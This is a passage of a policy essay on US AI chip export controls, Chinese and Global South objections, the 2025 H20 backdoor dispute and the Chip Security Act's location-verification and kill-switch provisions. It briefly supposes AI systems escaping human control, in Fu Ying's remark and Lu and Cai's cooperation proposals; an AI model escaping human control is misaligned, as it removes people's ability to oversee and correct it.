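BIS's history supports this. In February 2015, before OpenAI existed, it restricted exports to four Chinese organizations because it believed their supercomputers supported nuclear weapons work. It added more supercomputing organizations in 2019 and 2021 over military ties. The October 2022 rule tightened restrictions on 28 Chinese entities already on BIS's list, including these organizations, and applied the same military reasoning to a whole class of chips. The rule came out almost two months before ChatGPT. Few members of Congress had thought about AI catastrophe by then, so a safety argument could have persuaded only a few specialists.

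Economic anxiety also predated the chip controls, and people could want to protect the US lead in technology for economic and military reasons without believing that AI might escape human control. In July 2021, Sullivan recalled that the United States had more than 35% of the world's chipmaking capacity in 1990 and had taken its advantage for granted (*Remarks by National Security Advisor Jake Sullivan at the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence Global Emerging Technology Summit*, 2021). The Special Competitive Studies Project, the think tank that hosted his 2022 speech, argues more broadly that losing the technology competition to China would shrink the US industrial base and reduce the country's military advantage. Mike Gallagher, who chaired the House committee on competition with China, praised the group for its work on "maintaining and growing" US military and technological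 advantages (*Chairman Gallagher's Virtual Remarks on the Threat of the CCP's Critical Technology Dominance*, 2023).

The role of commercial interests is less clear. The Internet Governance Project, a research group that opposes the controls, attributes the severity of recent bills in Congress to "special interest lobbying". Its example is Micron, the largest American maker of memory chips, which has pushed for the MATCH Act, a bill that would restrict chipmaking technology. Micron would gain because it competes with Chinese memory makers. But Micron is only one company, the MATCH Act is one of five bills the group lists, and the controls have cost most of the industry money. The same article cites an estimate by Federal Reserve economists that export controls since 2010 have reduced the value of affected American companies by $158 billion.

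### The controls without the safety case

The October 2022 restrictions on China would very probably have looked much the same if nobody had ever made a safety argument for them. BIS had been blacklisting particular organizations since 2015, and it had a military reason to restrict the chips themselves, because China's fusion of civilian and military research made it hard to tell civilian customers from military ones. The change may still have depended partly on people who thought about AI in terms of compute, without whom a purely military policy might have kept to blacklisting.

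The later growth of the controls can also be explained without safety arguments. In Ball's account, once Washington restricted a valuable physical good, people smuggled it or rented it abroad, and each attempt to close a gap extended the rules to more countries. Safety thinking may have mattered more to the AI Diffusion Rule, which the Internet Governance Project says rested on an assumption that superintelligence was imminent.

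The controls depended partly on allies, and there is little sign that warnings about AI won them over. Triolo says Washington dragged Japan and the Netherlands into the dispute against their will. In 2025 the White House proposed that if allies supplied what the controls stopped US companies from supplying, the US should respond with "secondary tariffs" and the foreign direct product rule, which extends US licensing to goods made abroad with American technology. Such threats suggest that the warnings had not been enough to persuade allies.

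The claim about function is most plausible for on-chip mechanisms. Designing them takes specialists in hardware security and AI, some of whom worked on the problem because they thought it might prevent a catastrophe, and would probably not have volunteered to help an export-control agency keep China behind. Without them, BIS might never have asked for chips that limit the scale of training, and location verification would have had fewer prototypes and advocates. Location verification would probably still have arrived, but later, because the scale of smuggling in 2024 gave the US government its own reason to find out where the chips had gone.

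## What do Chinese officials and scholars object to?

Chinese officials attack the national security case for US chip controls and seldom mention the safety case. Washington, too, has mostly defended the controls on military and economic grounds. Chinese scholars raise a wider range of objections, including one that uses the safety argument against the controls.

### What officials said in 2026

The Commerce Ministry came closest to accusing the US of technological hegemony on 27 July 2026, in a statement about AI models rather than chips. US officials had called for investigations of Chinese AI companies over distillation, which means training a model on the outputs of a stronger one. According to Xinhua's *China urges U.S. to stop threatening sanctions against Chinese AI firms* (2026), a ministry spokesperson called the threats of sanctions a typical form of "AI hegemony". The spokesperson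 argued that Chinese companies had released their models at nearly the same time as American companies, that some Chinese models were already among the leaders, and that many US companies distilled Chinese models too.

Close release dates are weak evidence against distillation, because a company can distill a rival's earlier model while training its own. The point about US companies is stronger, although the spokesperson named none. If US companies also distill rivals' models, penalizing only Chinese companies is hard to defend as protecting intellectual property. But the US officials had accused the Chinese companies of theft, not of endangering humanity, and none of this bears on whether limiting chips makes anyone safer.

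The Foreign Ministry addressed chips directly on 17 November, a day after the US Commerce Department issued its rule on remote access. The rule requires licences for advanced chips going to companies in Singapore, Thailand, Malaysia, Indonesia and Brazil, where the department saw a high risk of diversion to China. Xinhua's *U.S. chip export restrictions "typical economic coercion": Chinese foreign ministry* (2026) reports that spokesperson Guo Jiakun also accused Washington of "long-arm jurisdiction", the Chinese government's usual term for applying US law to conduct abroad. He said the United States had repeatedly overstretched the concept of national security, was suppressing China's high-tech industries, and had gone against understandings between the two governments.

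"Long-arm jurisdiction" fairly describes a rule that can stop a Taiwanese factory from supplying a Brazilian company. Whether the rule is also an abuse depends partly on whether chips reach China through those countries, which Guo didn't discuss. Even Nvidia's Jensen Huang, who wants to keep selling older chips to China, told Congress on 3 December that he believed smugglers were moving computers containing Nvidia chips. Although the US rule's title refers to "American super intelligence technology", Guo discussed only trade and national security, not whether superintelligence is dangerous or whether one country should control it.

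On 4 December Guo warned against a "technological iron curtain" while answering a question about the United Nations, according to the Foreign Ministry's briefing transcript (2026). The General Assembly had just adopted, for the fourth time, a Chinese resolution on international cooperation in the peaceful use of technology. Guo said that AI was advancing quickly while the gap between rich and poor countries widened, and that the vote showed how unpopular the abuse of export controls was. Dunya News' *Beijing warns against tech 'iron curtain' of export controls* (2026), a report from the news agency AFP, makes the remark look like a reply to Huang by placing it hours after his testimony. When Reuters asked about Huang at the same briefing, Guo said only that China opposed drawing ideological lines and treating trade and technology as security matters. A day earlier his colleague Mao Ning had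 told reporters only that China's position on the chip controls was consistent, the Beijing News (2026) reported.

The UN vote is evidence that many governments dislike restrictions on technology. But the resolution concerns "undue" restrictions, and a government could vote for it without thinking the US chip controls are undue.

Guo's complaint that trade is being treated as a security issue resembles securitization theory, and like the theory it leaves open whether the threat is real. To show that Washington has stretched national security too far, Chinese officials would have to say where legitimate security concerns end, for instance by identifying chips with no significant military use. They don't do so in these statements.

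China would gain if the controls ended, so its officials' objections are weak evidence, just as US officials' defense of the controls is. Chinese academics have little freedom to defend US policy in print, so agreement among them is also weak evidence. Their concessions are more informative because they don't help Beijing's case.

### Fu Ying's safety argument against the controls

In *Cooperation for AI safety must transcend geopolitical interference* (2025), Fu Ying, a former vice foreign minister now at Tsinghua University, described two levels of concern about AI safety in China, one about present uses and one about future risks and international cooperation. She proposed geopolitical interference as a third. She argued that people can keep AI under control only if the United States and China work together, and that American efforts to block China's technology damage the atmosphere for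 cooperation. She recalled telling Henry Kissinger in 2019 that if countries used advanced AI against each other, "the machines are more likely to gain the upper hand".

Fu's argument depends on AI being dangerous, so supporters of chip controls can't answer her by saying that she underestimates AI. They disagree with her about whether the controls reduce the danger on balance. Controls might slow a race by leaving one side with fewer chips, or they might make both sides race harder and talk less. Fu considers only the second possibility. She also attributes the loss of cooperation to the United States. She mentions China's support for testing AI systems for risks, but doesn't name any limit that Beijing would accept on its own models in return for chips.

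Her claim that the controls damage cooperation is plausible, but more cooperation has continued than she expected. China took part in the Bletchley summit after the first chip controls, and by her account Chinese scientists stayed in close contact with foreign colleagues. According to AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026), in September 2026 the two governments set up a dialogue and a channel for reporting incidents involving advanced AI. There might have been more cooperation without the controls, and Guo's complaint in November about broken understandings suggests that new controls could still put cooperation at risk.

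### American inspectors in foreign data centers

Yao Xu and Li Chenyao of Fudan University object to the United States inspecting other countries' computers. (Chinese regulators' suspicions in 2025 about hidden features in Nvidia's H20 chip were a separate dispute.) In Fudan University's *The Trump Administration's New AI Export Review Shift* (2026), they analyze a draft US rule that leaked in early March 2026 and that the government withdrew within about a week. It would have set conditions according to the size of the purchase:

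- For fewer than 1,000 of Nvidia's GB300 chips, a buyer could have used an exemption, which Yao and Li expected to come with strict checks on customers.
- For larger purchases, the buyer would probably have needed US approval before applying for a licence.
- For more than 200,000 chips, the buyer's government would have had to give security assurances, and the buyer would have had to invest in American AI.

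Yao and Li argue that under such a rule, US officials could claim the authority to enter data centers in other countries, inspect the servers and read their operating logs. The data centers would still be on those countries' soil but would increasingly function as a US "enclave". Their example is Nscale, a British company that plans to supply Microsoft with computing power from 200,000 GB300 chips. All of its European sites would be open to US scrutiny. A company in that position could refuse to disclose its customers and probably get no chips, or disclose them and lose their trust.

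"Enclave" is too strong a word. A host country would keep its courts and police, and many countries admit international nuclear inspectors without feeling that they have lost territory. But nuclear inspectors work for an international agency, while chip inspectors would work for one government that could change the terms alone. This part of the objection holds even if the danger is real and the inspections catch every smuggler, because the host country would still have no say in what the inspectors look for. Of the Chinese arguments, this one gives the most concrete support to the claim that US power over chips is illegitimate because the people subject to it have no say in how it is used.

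Yao and Li's evidence is weaker than their argument. They relied on press reports about a rule that never took effect, and filled in the details from existing US practice and a pending bill. Several of the most intrusive powers they describe are their own forecasts. They also give a good reason for inspections. They cite media reports that the company Megaspeed bought chips through subsidiaries in Malaysia and rented out the computing power to foreign customers. Location checks can't detect such rentals, so a regulator who wanted to stop them would need customer records, which is the intrusion Yao and Li object to.

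The investment condition is the hardest part of the draft to defend on security grounds, because investing in American AI companies does nothing to stop smuggling or misuse. One critic they quote, Saif Khan, was a national security official under President Biden and had no stake in China's case. He thought the draft could help keep the technology from spreading, but said its global scope raised concerns that the Trump administration wanted leverage over allies. However, a White House official told the news outlet Axios that the draft didn't reflect President Trump's policy.

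### A US policy without the safety talk

In *特朗普 2.0 时期中美人工智能博弈的新阶段* (2025) ("Trump Administration 2.0 and the New Stage of China-US AI Competition"), Lu Chuanying and Cai Yue of Tongji University write that the Biden administration pursued both technological superiority and rules for AI safety. They think US policy changed in Trump's second term, when Washington put competitive advantage above safety and sought to make its lead over China permanent rather than just maintain it.

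By their account, Washington dropped much of its safety language while the controls kept growing. If they are right, the controls evidently had other support, which counts against the view that they depend on safety arguments.

But Lu and Cai overstate how much US AI policy changed. They credit the Trump administration with tightening "Buy American" requirements in February 2024, when Biden was president. They also acknowledge that two White House memoranda from 2025 kept some requirements for managing AI risks. Chip policy changed less than AI policy in general, because the US government officially justified it on military grounds from the start.

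They still see room for cooperation on dangers that neither country can contain alone, such as military AI that escapes control and AI attacks on critical infrastructure. They suggest a crisis hotline like those of the Cold War, common methods for testing models, and continued university exchanges. They expected agreements between the governments to be extremely difficult while Trump was in office. The dialogue and incident channel of September 2026 suggest that they were too pessimistic, but had a good sense of what the governments might agree on.

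Lu and Cai also concede that AI blurs the line between civilian and military uses, which is much the same premise as that of the US argument from military-civil fusion. They propose that the two countries complement each other in civilian AI, which assumes that civilian uses can be distinguished from military ones. They recommend building trust between the governments, but trust wouldn't enable an American exporter to see what a buyer was doing with its chips.

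Military-civil fusion is a better reason for withholding chips from China than for claiming that doing so protects humanity. Beijing could make the same argument about American AI, and Lu and Cai point out that the Pentagon's research agency has put more than $2 billion into military AI programs since 2018. The argument also has no obvious limit, since almost any civilian advance might help an army. Chinese officials' complaints about overstretched national security would be stronger if they pointed out this lack of a limit.

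### Technological autonomy as part of sovereignty

Zhao Jingwu, a legal scholar at Beihang University in Beijing, makes the most general argument. In *人工智能治理中的技术自主权* (2025) ("Technological Autonomy in AI Governance"), he starts from the claim that states have sovereignty over their own cyberspace, which consists of equipment, data and the technologies that run it. Scholars extended sovereignty to data as data became important to national security, and Zhao argues that the same reasoning now applies to AI. He concludes that each state has the right to manage its own technological development, to choose its partners, and to take countermeasures of equal strength against interference. He counts US restrictions on chip exports as interference.

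Zhao accepts that states may compete in their own interest and keep AI systems they consider unsafe out of their markets. He thinks competition goes too far when one state makes others follow its rules. He acknowledges that it is hard to say which acts violate technological autonomy, and he replaces that question with several narrower ones, which he leaves open.

Zhao's principle supports a good objection to US licensing of foreign-made goods, but not his broader objection to export controls in general. A right to develop technology doesn't include a right to buy it from an unwilling seller. If China may choose its partners, so may the United States, and refusing to sell American-made chips to China would respect both countries' autonomy. The principle has more force when Washington stops a Taiwanese or Dutch company from selling to China, because on Zhao's view that choice belongs to somebody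 else. US control over foreign-made goods is also what the Foreign Ministry means by long-arm jurisdiction.

Sovereignty is also a poor guide to dangers that cross borders. Zhao holds that no outsider may impose its ethical standards on another state's AI, directly or indirectly. But if a state carelessly built a system that could disable other countries' hospitals, its AI development would concern those countries too. Zhao could reply that states should agree on common limits by treaty, but the others would have few options if the careless state refused to sign.

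### China's own export controls

AFP's December report also mentioned that Beijing had proposed its own export controls on AI tools trained with sensitive data and capable of hacking. Two ministries published the proposal on 16 October 2026 and took comments until 15 November. It would add 40 technologies to China's list of export bans and restrictions, 23 of them in AI, 12 in solar power and 5 in biomedicine, according to Xinhua's *China mulls banning, restricting export of some AI, biomedicine, photovoltaic technologies* (2026). Under the ministries' official notice (2026), exporters already have to register transfers of the listed technologies.

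The draft would ban exports of 14 technologies and restrict exports of the other 26. The bans would cover software that uses AI to write and mutate malicious code. Global Times' *China adds 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and PV for export controls* (2026) reports that the bans would also cover the core technology of large models trained on key sensitive national data, and AI agents that serve defense, core government work or critical infrastructure. The restrictions would cover AI tools for finding software vulnerabilities, as well as the design of some advanced AI chips.

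Chinese officials used a safety argument to justify these controls. In its answers to reporters (2026), the Commerce Ministry warned that non-state actors might obtain such tools and endanger both China and humanity's common security, and it said the controls would help keep AI under human control. The US rule of October 2022 contained no such argument. The ministry added that other major economies also had controls and that China was following common international practice.

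Cui Fan, a professor at the University of International Business and Economics in Beijing, defended China's draft controls on technology exports by telling Global Times that the United States, the European Union, Japan and others all regularly manage such exports. The same argument works equally well as a defense of the American controls, which weakens any Chinese objection to export controls as such. A critic who accepts it has to argue that the US controls are worse in some particular way.

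Two differences between the Chinese draft and the US rules support that critic. The Commerce Ministry says in Xinhua's Chinese-language report (2026) that the draft applies only if a restricted technology moves from China to another country, so it gives China no authority over goods made elsewhere. The draft also leaves out technologies already public through open-source releases or academic papers, and foreigners could still use restricted models through websites, apps and programming interfaces. The US rule of November 2026, by contrast, restricts remote use of chips.

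The exemption for remote use fits both a safety motive and a commercial one. A company that runs its model on its own servers can watch for misuse and cut off a dangerous customer. But the customer also stays dependent on the company and never gets the technology, as happens to those who rent American computing power.

Other parts of the draft look more like protection of an industrial lead. The proposal also covers solar cells, which raise no fears about loss of human control. Global Times notes that Chinese companies lead in perovskite cells, whose production technology would fall under a ban. The Commerce Ministry also promised to take technologies off the list once they were no longer advanced, whereas a list based only on danger would drop a technology when it stopped being dangerous or when everybody already had it. According to DIGITIMES's *China's proposed AI export controls target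 top-ranked foundation models, advanced agents* (2026), the draft is aimed at top-ranked models. These may well be the most dangerous, but a ranking measures who is ahead. The ministry also promised easier terms for some exports to fellow members of the World AI Cooperation Organization, a body that China proposed.

Beijing has mixed safety with national advantage, much as critics accuse Washington of doing. That makes its officials less credible when they object on principle, but it doesn't justify the American controls. A Malaysian company that needs Washington's permission to buy chips has the same complaint whatever China does.

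### Where the Chinese critics disagree

The critics disagree about how freely AI should spread. When the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio worried that bad actors would misuse open-source AI, Fu replied that openness helps people find and fix weaknesses sooner. The Commerce Ministry's fear of non-state actors is close to Bengio's, although its draft makes open-source exports easier. In July 2026, according to Reuters reporting carried by AsiaOne, Chinese authorities also talked with companies including Alibaba and ByteDance about limiting foreign access to the country's most advanced models. Some officials may therefore be less comfortable with openness than Fu is.

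They also differ on what the United States is doing wrong. Lu and Cai say it is attempting a total blockade of algorithms, computing power and talent, with a few tactical exceptions. If that is the problem, selling China more chips would help solve it. Yao and Li, writing five months later, saw Washington moving from broad restrictions toward selective sales of complete American AI systems. They argue that cutting China off completely could speed up development of Chinese substitutes, while limited sales of weaker chips could keep foreign competitors behind for longer. By that reasoning, Huang's proposal to sell China older chips might serve American dominance better than a ban.

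## Why did tracking features in chips become a dispute about backdoors?

A backdoor is a hidden way into a computer system that bypasses its owner. In the summer of 2025, Chinese authorities suggested that Nvidia might have built one into the H20, the chip it had designed for China under earlier US limits. They relied mostly on public statements by American politicians and researchers about features those people wanted or thought possible.

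### The H20 dispute

On 15 May, four Republicans and four Democrats introduced the U.S. House of Representatives' *Chip Security Act* (2025), the House version of Senator Cotton's bill. It would have required location verification for exported AI chips. In late July the White House told agencies to explore the same idea.

On 21 July, China's Ministry of State Security warned that foreign hardware manufacturers might use backdoors to control devices remotely, and suggested that people in sensitive posts use Chinese chips. Ten days later the Cyberspace Administration of China, the country's internet regulator, summoned Nvidia.

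Geopolitechs' *China Summons Nvidia Over H20 Chip Backdoor Risks* (2025) translates the regulator's statement. In it, the regulator claimed that serious security problems in Nvidia's chips had recently come to light, but did not describe any. It also said that US lawmakers had called for tracking features in exported chips, and that unnamed "experts in the US AI field" had revealed that Nvidia's tracking and remote shutdown technologies were mature. The regulator told Nvidia to explain the risks and submit supporting documents. Nvidia replied the same evening that its chips had no backdoors and gave nobody a way to access or control them remotely.

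On 10 August Yuyuan Tantian, a social media account linked to the state broadcaster CCTV, called the H20 outdated and bad for the environment as well as unsafe, and suggested that a hardware backdoor could allow remote shutdown. Chinese skepticism about the chip had also grown for commercial reasons. Geopolitechs reports that it rose sharply after US officials called the H20 a "fourth-generation" chip and said that selling it could help curb Huawei's growth in China.

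A summons can lead to a formal cybersecurity review, though it is not itself a penalty under Chinese law. The American memory maker Micron failed such a review in May 2023, less than two months after it began, and some Chinese operators of critical infrastructure had to stop buying its products. Nvidia therefore had a lot to lose even if the regulator never found anything.

### How research became evidence

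American researchers had been publishing designs for both technologies well before the summons. The regulator was roughly right about tracking. CNAS had described location verification as ready to implement. According to an MIT Technology Review report relayed by Newsroom America, Nvidia privately told Representative Bill Foster, one of the bill's sponsors, that the bill's tracking requirements were technically doable.

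The claim about remote shutdown was much weaker. Making a chip stop on command is not especially hard if its owner cooperates, but a government would need a shut-off that a hostile owner could not disable. O'Gara and colleagues treat that kind of tamper resistance as an open research problem.

The regulator also inferred from what engineers might build that Nvidia might already have built it. A bill that had not passed could not have required anything in chips Nvidia had already sold, and a paper proposing a feature is not evidence that the feature exists. If Nvidia had hidden such a feature in its chips, researchers outside the company probably would not have known.

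Still, Chinese buyers had some reason to worry. Buyers can't fully inspect a modern chip, so they have to rely partly on what they know about its maker and the maker's government. By July 2025 they knew that members of Congress wanted exported chips to report their location and that Washington think tanks had studied ways to limit chips remotely. These efforts made a future shut-off more likely, though they were little evidence about whether the H20 could be shut off.

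The episode fits poorly with the charge that safety research legitimizes US power. Some of the researchers hoped their work would support international agreements, but in China it made American chips look more threatening. If the two governments ever want to use chip features to verify limits on AI, Chinese officials will have to accept technology that one of their own regulators has linked to backdoors.

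### What each feature could do to an owner

The word "backdoor" covers features that would give outsiders quite different powers. Suppose a Malaysian company owns a data center full of American chips.

A location check would let someone else see where the chips are. If one had moved or stopped responding, the company might face an inspection, a fine or the loss of future shipments, but the chips would keep working in the meantime.

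A usage report would reveal some of what the chips were doing, such as whether thousands of them were training one large model. A detailed report could also expose the company's customers or trade secrets. This is a greater intrusion, because the disclosure can harm even a company that follows every rule.

A remote shut-off would let someone else stop the data center. It could be coercive even if nobody ever used it, because the Malaysian government would have to consider the possibility of a shutdown in any dispute with Washington. Anyone who stole the keys might also be able to use it.

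None of these features has to be a backdoor in the strict sense, because a feature that Congress required and Nvidia documented would not be hidden. But documenting the shut-off wouldn't do much to reassure the owner, who objects to somebody else being able to turn off the chip.

| Feature | Chip Security Act, May 2025 | Text offered for the defense bill, June 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Location check | Required | One of several permitted methods |
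| Usage report | Commerce must study it | Not named |
| Remote shut-off | Commerce must study ways to alter illegally acquired chips | Not required; the text names a "kill switch" as something it does not direct |

### What the bill requires

The original House bill gave the Commerce Department 180 days to require location verification. Within a year, Commerce also had to study further features, including "workload verification" and methods to "modify the functionality" of illegally acquired chips. If the commerce secretary judged any of these features appropriate, the secretary had to make them compulsory within two years. The bill would therefore have let Commerce require a shut-off without another vote in Congress. The Chinese regulator cited unnamed experts rather than this clause, which would have been better evidence of American intentions.

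Lawmakers had begun to loosen the bill before Beijing complained. The U.S. House of Representatives' *Draft ANS for Chip Security Act* (2025), a redraft dated 15 July, extended the 180-day deadline to a year and already listed on-site audits. Rehman assumes that industry pressure, mainly from the Semiconductor Industry Association, led to the longer deadlines. That seems more likely than a concession to China, given the dates.

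The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved a revised version of the Chip Security Act on 26 March 2026. The vote was 42–0 according to *UNANIMOUS*, an announcement by the office of the bill's lead sponsor, Rep. Bill Huizenga, but Bloomberg Government's *Chip Security Bill Advances in House After Super Micro Case* (2026) reported a voice vote. A week earlier, prosecutors had charged a co-founder of the server maker Super Micro with diverting Nvidia processors to Chinese buyers. In the committee's *Chairman Mast, HFAC, Advances Chip Security Act* (2026), its chairman, Brian Mast, said the bill was about "winning the AI Arms Race".

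The committee version requires a "chip security mechanism" that can show whether a chip has gone to a forbidden destination. Rehman counts about four options, any one of which would satisfy the requirement, with Commerce deciding which. The U.S. House of Representatives' *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (2026), the version that Huizenga offered for the annual defense bill in June, sets them out:

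- periodic audits or inventories at the buyer's site
- periodic statements by a company that all its chips are accounted for
- location checks in which the chip answers a trusted server
- any other method that Commerce finds reliable enough.

The June text would let Commerce send auditors instead of requiring changes to the chip, but some supporters describe something stricter. FDD Action's *Action Alert* (2026), a campaign group's summary from the day before the committee vote, lists a requirement for location verification before export. In December Senator Elizabeth Warren said that "any chip that leaves the United States should be tagged".

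The option to rely on company statements treats American and foreign owners differently. An American company that keeps secure control of its chips in Malaysia could vouch for them itself, while a Malaysian company could do so only if Commerce judged it reliable. Commerce could also vary the requirements by region and company to suit US foreign policy, and chips inside the United States would be exempt. That exemption makes sense in a law against smuggling, but it wouldn't in a law meant to detect dangerous uses of AI, because American companies own so many of the chips.

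The June text says it does not direct Commerce to require anything that hinders a chip's functions, "such as a kill switch or geofencing mechanism" (geofencing would make a chip stop working outside a permitted area). It also does not direct Commerce to require location checks that need physical changes to hardware. These clauses are reassuring, but as worded they do not prohibit Commerce from requiring such features. The same passage leaves Commerce's other export-control powers intact, and another calls for Commerce to examine any method it considers appropriate for preventing unauthorized use.

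### Where the bill stands

In July 2026 lawmakers moved to put three chip bills, including this one, into the defense bill. Beijing called the measures a threat to global supply chains (Chow, 2026, *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*). In November House Speaker Mike Johnson said support in Congress for limits on chip exports to China was growing (The Korea Times, 2026, *China's access to Nvidia chips in doubt as curbs gain traction*).

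Tim Scott, who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, approved the bills on 3 December. He was the last lawmaker whose approval they needed. According to *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China in Must-Pass Defence Bill* (Faisal, 2026), House and Senate leaders had already agreed to include them in the defense bill. As of 4 December, Congress had not released the final text, which could still differ from the June version. Faisal describes the Chip Security Act as requiring "location tracking or inventory monitoring", which suggests that it still allows a choice of methods. Congress has passed a defense bill every year for more than half a century, so the measure will probably become law.

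### How well location checks work

In September 2026 CSET, which Triolo calls an early driver of the focus on choke points, published *Tracking AI Chips*, the most careful assessment so far. It compares ways of locating a chip by how accurate, secure, verifiable and repeatable they are. Physical inspections and location checks by trusted servers did better than video inspections, inventory software or asking owners to mail chips in. Server checks are also cheaper than inspections and easier to expand as the number of chips grows.

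CSET calls the cost "feasible but non-trivial" and concludes that the checks would help enforcement by producing leads and making smuggling more expensive. It also warns that they have significant shortcomings, which limit their net value and have received too little attention. Given CSET's history, one might have expected it to oversell the idea, so these reservations deserve some weight.

Because a lead is only a reason to look further, CSET recommends combining server checks with physical inspections. Even with location checks, then, foreign data centers may still face the visits that Yao and Li object to. There might be fewer visits, since inspectors could concentrate on chips that failed the check.

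CSET wants one body to be responsible for knowing where each chip should be. It recommends that a third party run the servers, so that chipmakers don't have the conflict of interest of checking themselves. But BIS would certify that third party, and the buyer's government would have no say. Other designs would share control among governments.

### Does reporting lead to a shut-off?

There is a fairly good technical argument that a tamper-resistant location check provides part of a shut-off, though not the part that does the most harm. The check needs a secret key that the owner can't copy and software that the owner can't alter. A shut-off would need both of these, along with a way to throttle the chip and a rule for when to do so. If the chip accepts software updates, the maker might be able to add some of the missing parts after the sale.

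If a check shows that a smuggled chip is in Shenzhen, BIS can penalize the company that lost it but can't send someone to seize it. After enough such cases, officials would also want a way to disable chips remotely. Optional tracking software can also become a condition of sale. Nvidia's December 2025 monitoring tool was optional, but on 30 November 2026, according to Faisal, the company said it would require companies outside the United States that specialize in renting out AI chips to adopt its Fleet Intelligence software, which can track processors for US government audits.

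The bill has instead become less demanding. Between May 2025 and June 2026, it stopped naming usage reports and altered functionality as subjects for study, made location checks optional, and changed Commerce's duty to require further features into a power to do so. The March version required the final rule to make companies report failed checks, but the June version only permits this. If tracking led naturally to shut-offs, we would expect the bill to have moved at least slightly toward them while Congress was worried about smuggling. But the changes probably reflect industry lobbying more than concern for foreign owners, and chipmakers might not resist a shut-off that affected only stolen chips.

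Supporters reply, much as O'Gara and colleagues do, that better tracking would permit narrower controls. The original bill said that detecting smuggling could allow "increased flexibility in export controls" and larger shipments to more countries. The argument is sensible in the case of Malaysia, which faces a licence requirement because US officials fear that chips will pass through it to China.

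But the bill doesn't guarantee this. Under the June text, Commerce would include any recommendations for looser controls in its report to Congress, but it wouldn't have to make any. Foreign owners would therefore accept the tracking before knowing whether they would get anything in return. CNAS had proposed a firmer exchange, in which chips with approved features would be exempt from new restrictions. So far the restrictions have grown alongside the plans for tracking. BIS added licence requirements for five countries in November 2026, and the defense bill would combine the Chip Security Act with a ban of at least 18 months on selling Nvidia's Blackwell-generation chips to China.

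China can't expect even this uncertain benefit. Washington restricts China's access because of who would use the chips, so proof of their location wouldn't remove the reason for the controls. Washington had also allowed Nvidia to sell H20s to China, so a location check on an H20 in Shanghai would only have shown that the chip was in a permitted country. For Beijing, the check offered no protection or extra chips in return for the risk, so Chinese officials had good reason to object to it even if they never believed the H20 contained a backdoor.

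## What do critics from the Global South object to?

The US aims its chip controls at China. The controls affect most countries in Africa, Latin America and southern Asia, loosely called the Global South, as buyers, possible smuggling routes or data center sites. Most of these countries have few AI chips, and they had few before the controls applied to them.

### Where the chips are

Lehdonvirta, Wú and Hawkins (2024) produced the best-known map of AI compute, in *Compute North vs. Compute South*, by checking the websites and customer interfaces of three American and three Chinese cloud companies in October 2023. They listed every "cloud region" (a cluster of connected data centers near a named city) and noted which of five Nvidia chips customers could rent there.

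The researchers found 187 regions in 39 countries, but only 101 of them, in 30 countries, offered any of the chips. China had 27 of those 101 regions and the United States had 22, together almost as many as the rest of the world. The researchers then grouped countries by the best chip available in each.

| Group | Best Nvidia chips for rent, October 2023 | Countries |
|---|---|---|
| Compute North | A100 or H100, suited to training models | 17, including the United States, China and India |
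| Compute South | V100, from 2017, better suited to running finished models | 13, including Brazil, Indonesia, Malaysia and South Africa |
| Compute Desert | None | All the others, including nearly all of the poorest |

A government in the first group could demand an audit before anyone trained a model in local data centers. A government in the second group has some power over which systems run locally, but little over how developers build them. Poor countries in the third group have almost no way to regulate AI through compute.

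The census has large gaps. It recorded types of chip but not quantities, and it left out private clusters, smaller providers and Google's own AI chips. It placed Taiwan, the home of TSMC, in the Compute South because it ignored manufacturing. It placed the United Arab Emirates in the Compute Desert, although the country is now building some of the world's largest AI data centers.

In a second study, *AI Compute Sovereignty*, Hawkins, Lehdonvirta and Wu (2025) also asked who owned the data centers and whose chips were in them, this time for nine providers. ITPro's *So much for data sovereignty* reports that they found AI chips in 33 countries, 24 of which could support training. Brazil was the only such country in South America and South Africa the only one in Africa. If a country counts as sovereign only when domestic companies run the data centers on its soil, only the United States, China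 and a handful of European countries qualify.

Newer estimates measure the quantity of compute. According to *Geopolitics of AI*, a data collection from the research group Epoch AI, 72% of the AI compute added since 2022 was in the United States by October 2026 and about 10% was in China, leaving roughly 18% for everyone else, including Europe, Japan and the Gulf. He Yingchen (2026) reports in *美國獨佔全球AI算力逾七成 加速拉大與中國差距* ("US takes over 70% of global AI compute, widening gap with China") that the US share of new compute rose to 78% in the first half of 2026. Brookings' *How to bridge the global AI divide* puts Africa and Latin America together at 3% of world capacity.

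Lehdonvirta and colleagues thought export controls explained China's older chips but not why so many other countries had old ones too. The experts they interviewed pointed to the early concentration of AI developers in the United States and to how easy it was to send training jobs there from abroad.

Cheap electricity doesn't help poorer countries much either. *Cheap Energy Might Not Be Enough* (Lokshin 2026), a World Bank working paper, models trade in compute among 85 countries. Chips make up most of the cost and sell at world prices, so production costs differ by only 12–20% between countries. Expensive finance or a buyer's doubts about local data law can cancel out the advantage of lower production costs. If Washington abolished every licence, most countries in the Compute Desert would probably remain there. The licences matter more to countries that could afford large data centers, such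 as Brazil, India and Malaysia.

### Who defines the danger

Critics first object that the countries subject to the controls have too little say in them. US officials decide which capabilities are dangerous, which chips make them possible and which countries might let those chips reach China. A company in São Paulo or Jakarta faces the resulting delay, paperwork and risk of refusal.

Leaders of the BRICS group of emerging economies, which includes Brazil, India, China, South Africa and Indonesia, issued a statement on AI in July 2025. It called for global governance "with the United Nations at its core", according to MLex's *BRICS leaders call for global efforts for AI governance at Rio summit* (2025). The statement also favored open-source AI and worldwide sharing of technology, according to Cardoso's *BRICS calls for open source for technology in a statement on AI* (2025). Brazil's president,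 Luiz Inácio Lula da Silva, said that AI must not be "a privilege for the few". Malaysia, Bolivia and Cuba also endorsed the statement, according to D’Auria (2025), writing for the Brazilian presidency of BRICS.

In their summit's main declaration, BRICS leaders said that AI governance should "mitigate potential risks and address the needs of all countries", as quoted in TASS's *Global AI governance must address needs of all nations* (2025). Brazil, India and Indonesia had already gone further by signing the 2023 Bletchley declaration, which warned of possible catastrophic harm. Kenya and Nigeria, which are not full members of BRICS, signed it too. So safety advocates can fairly say that much of the Global South has accepted their premise that AI is risky, but in these declarations, none of those governments agreed that the US Commerce Department should decide who gets chips.

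BRICS is a less credible advocate of open access, though, because China signed the group's call to share technology and then proposed its own export bans fifteen months later.

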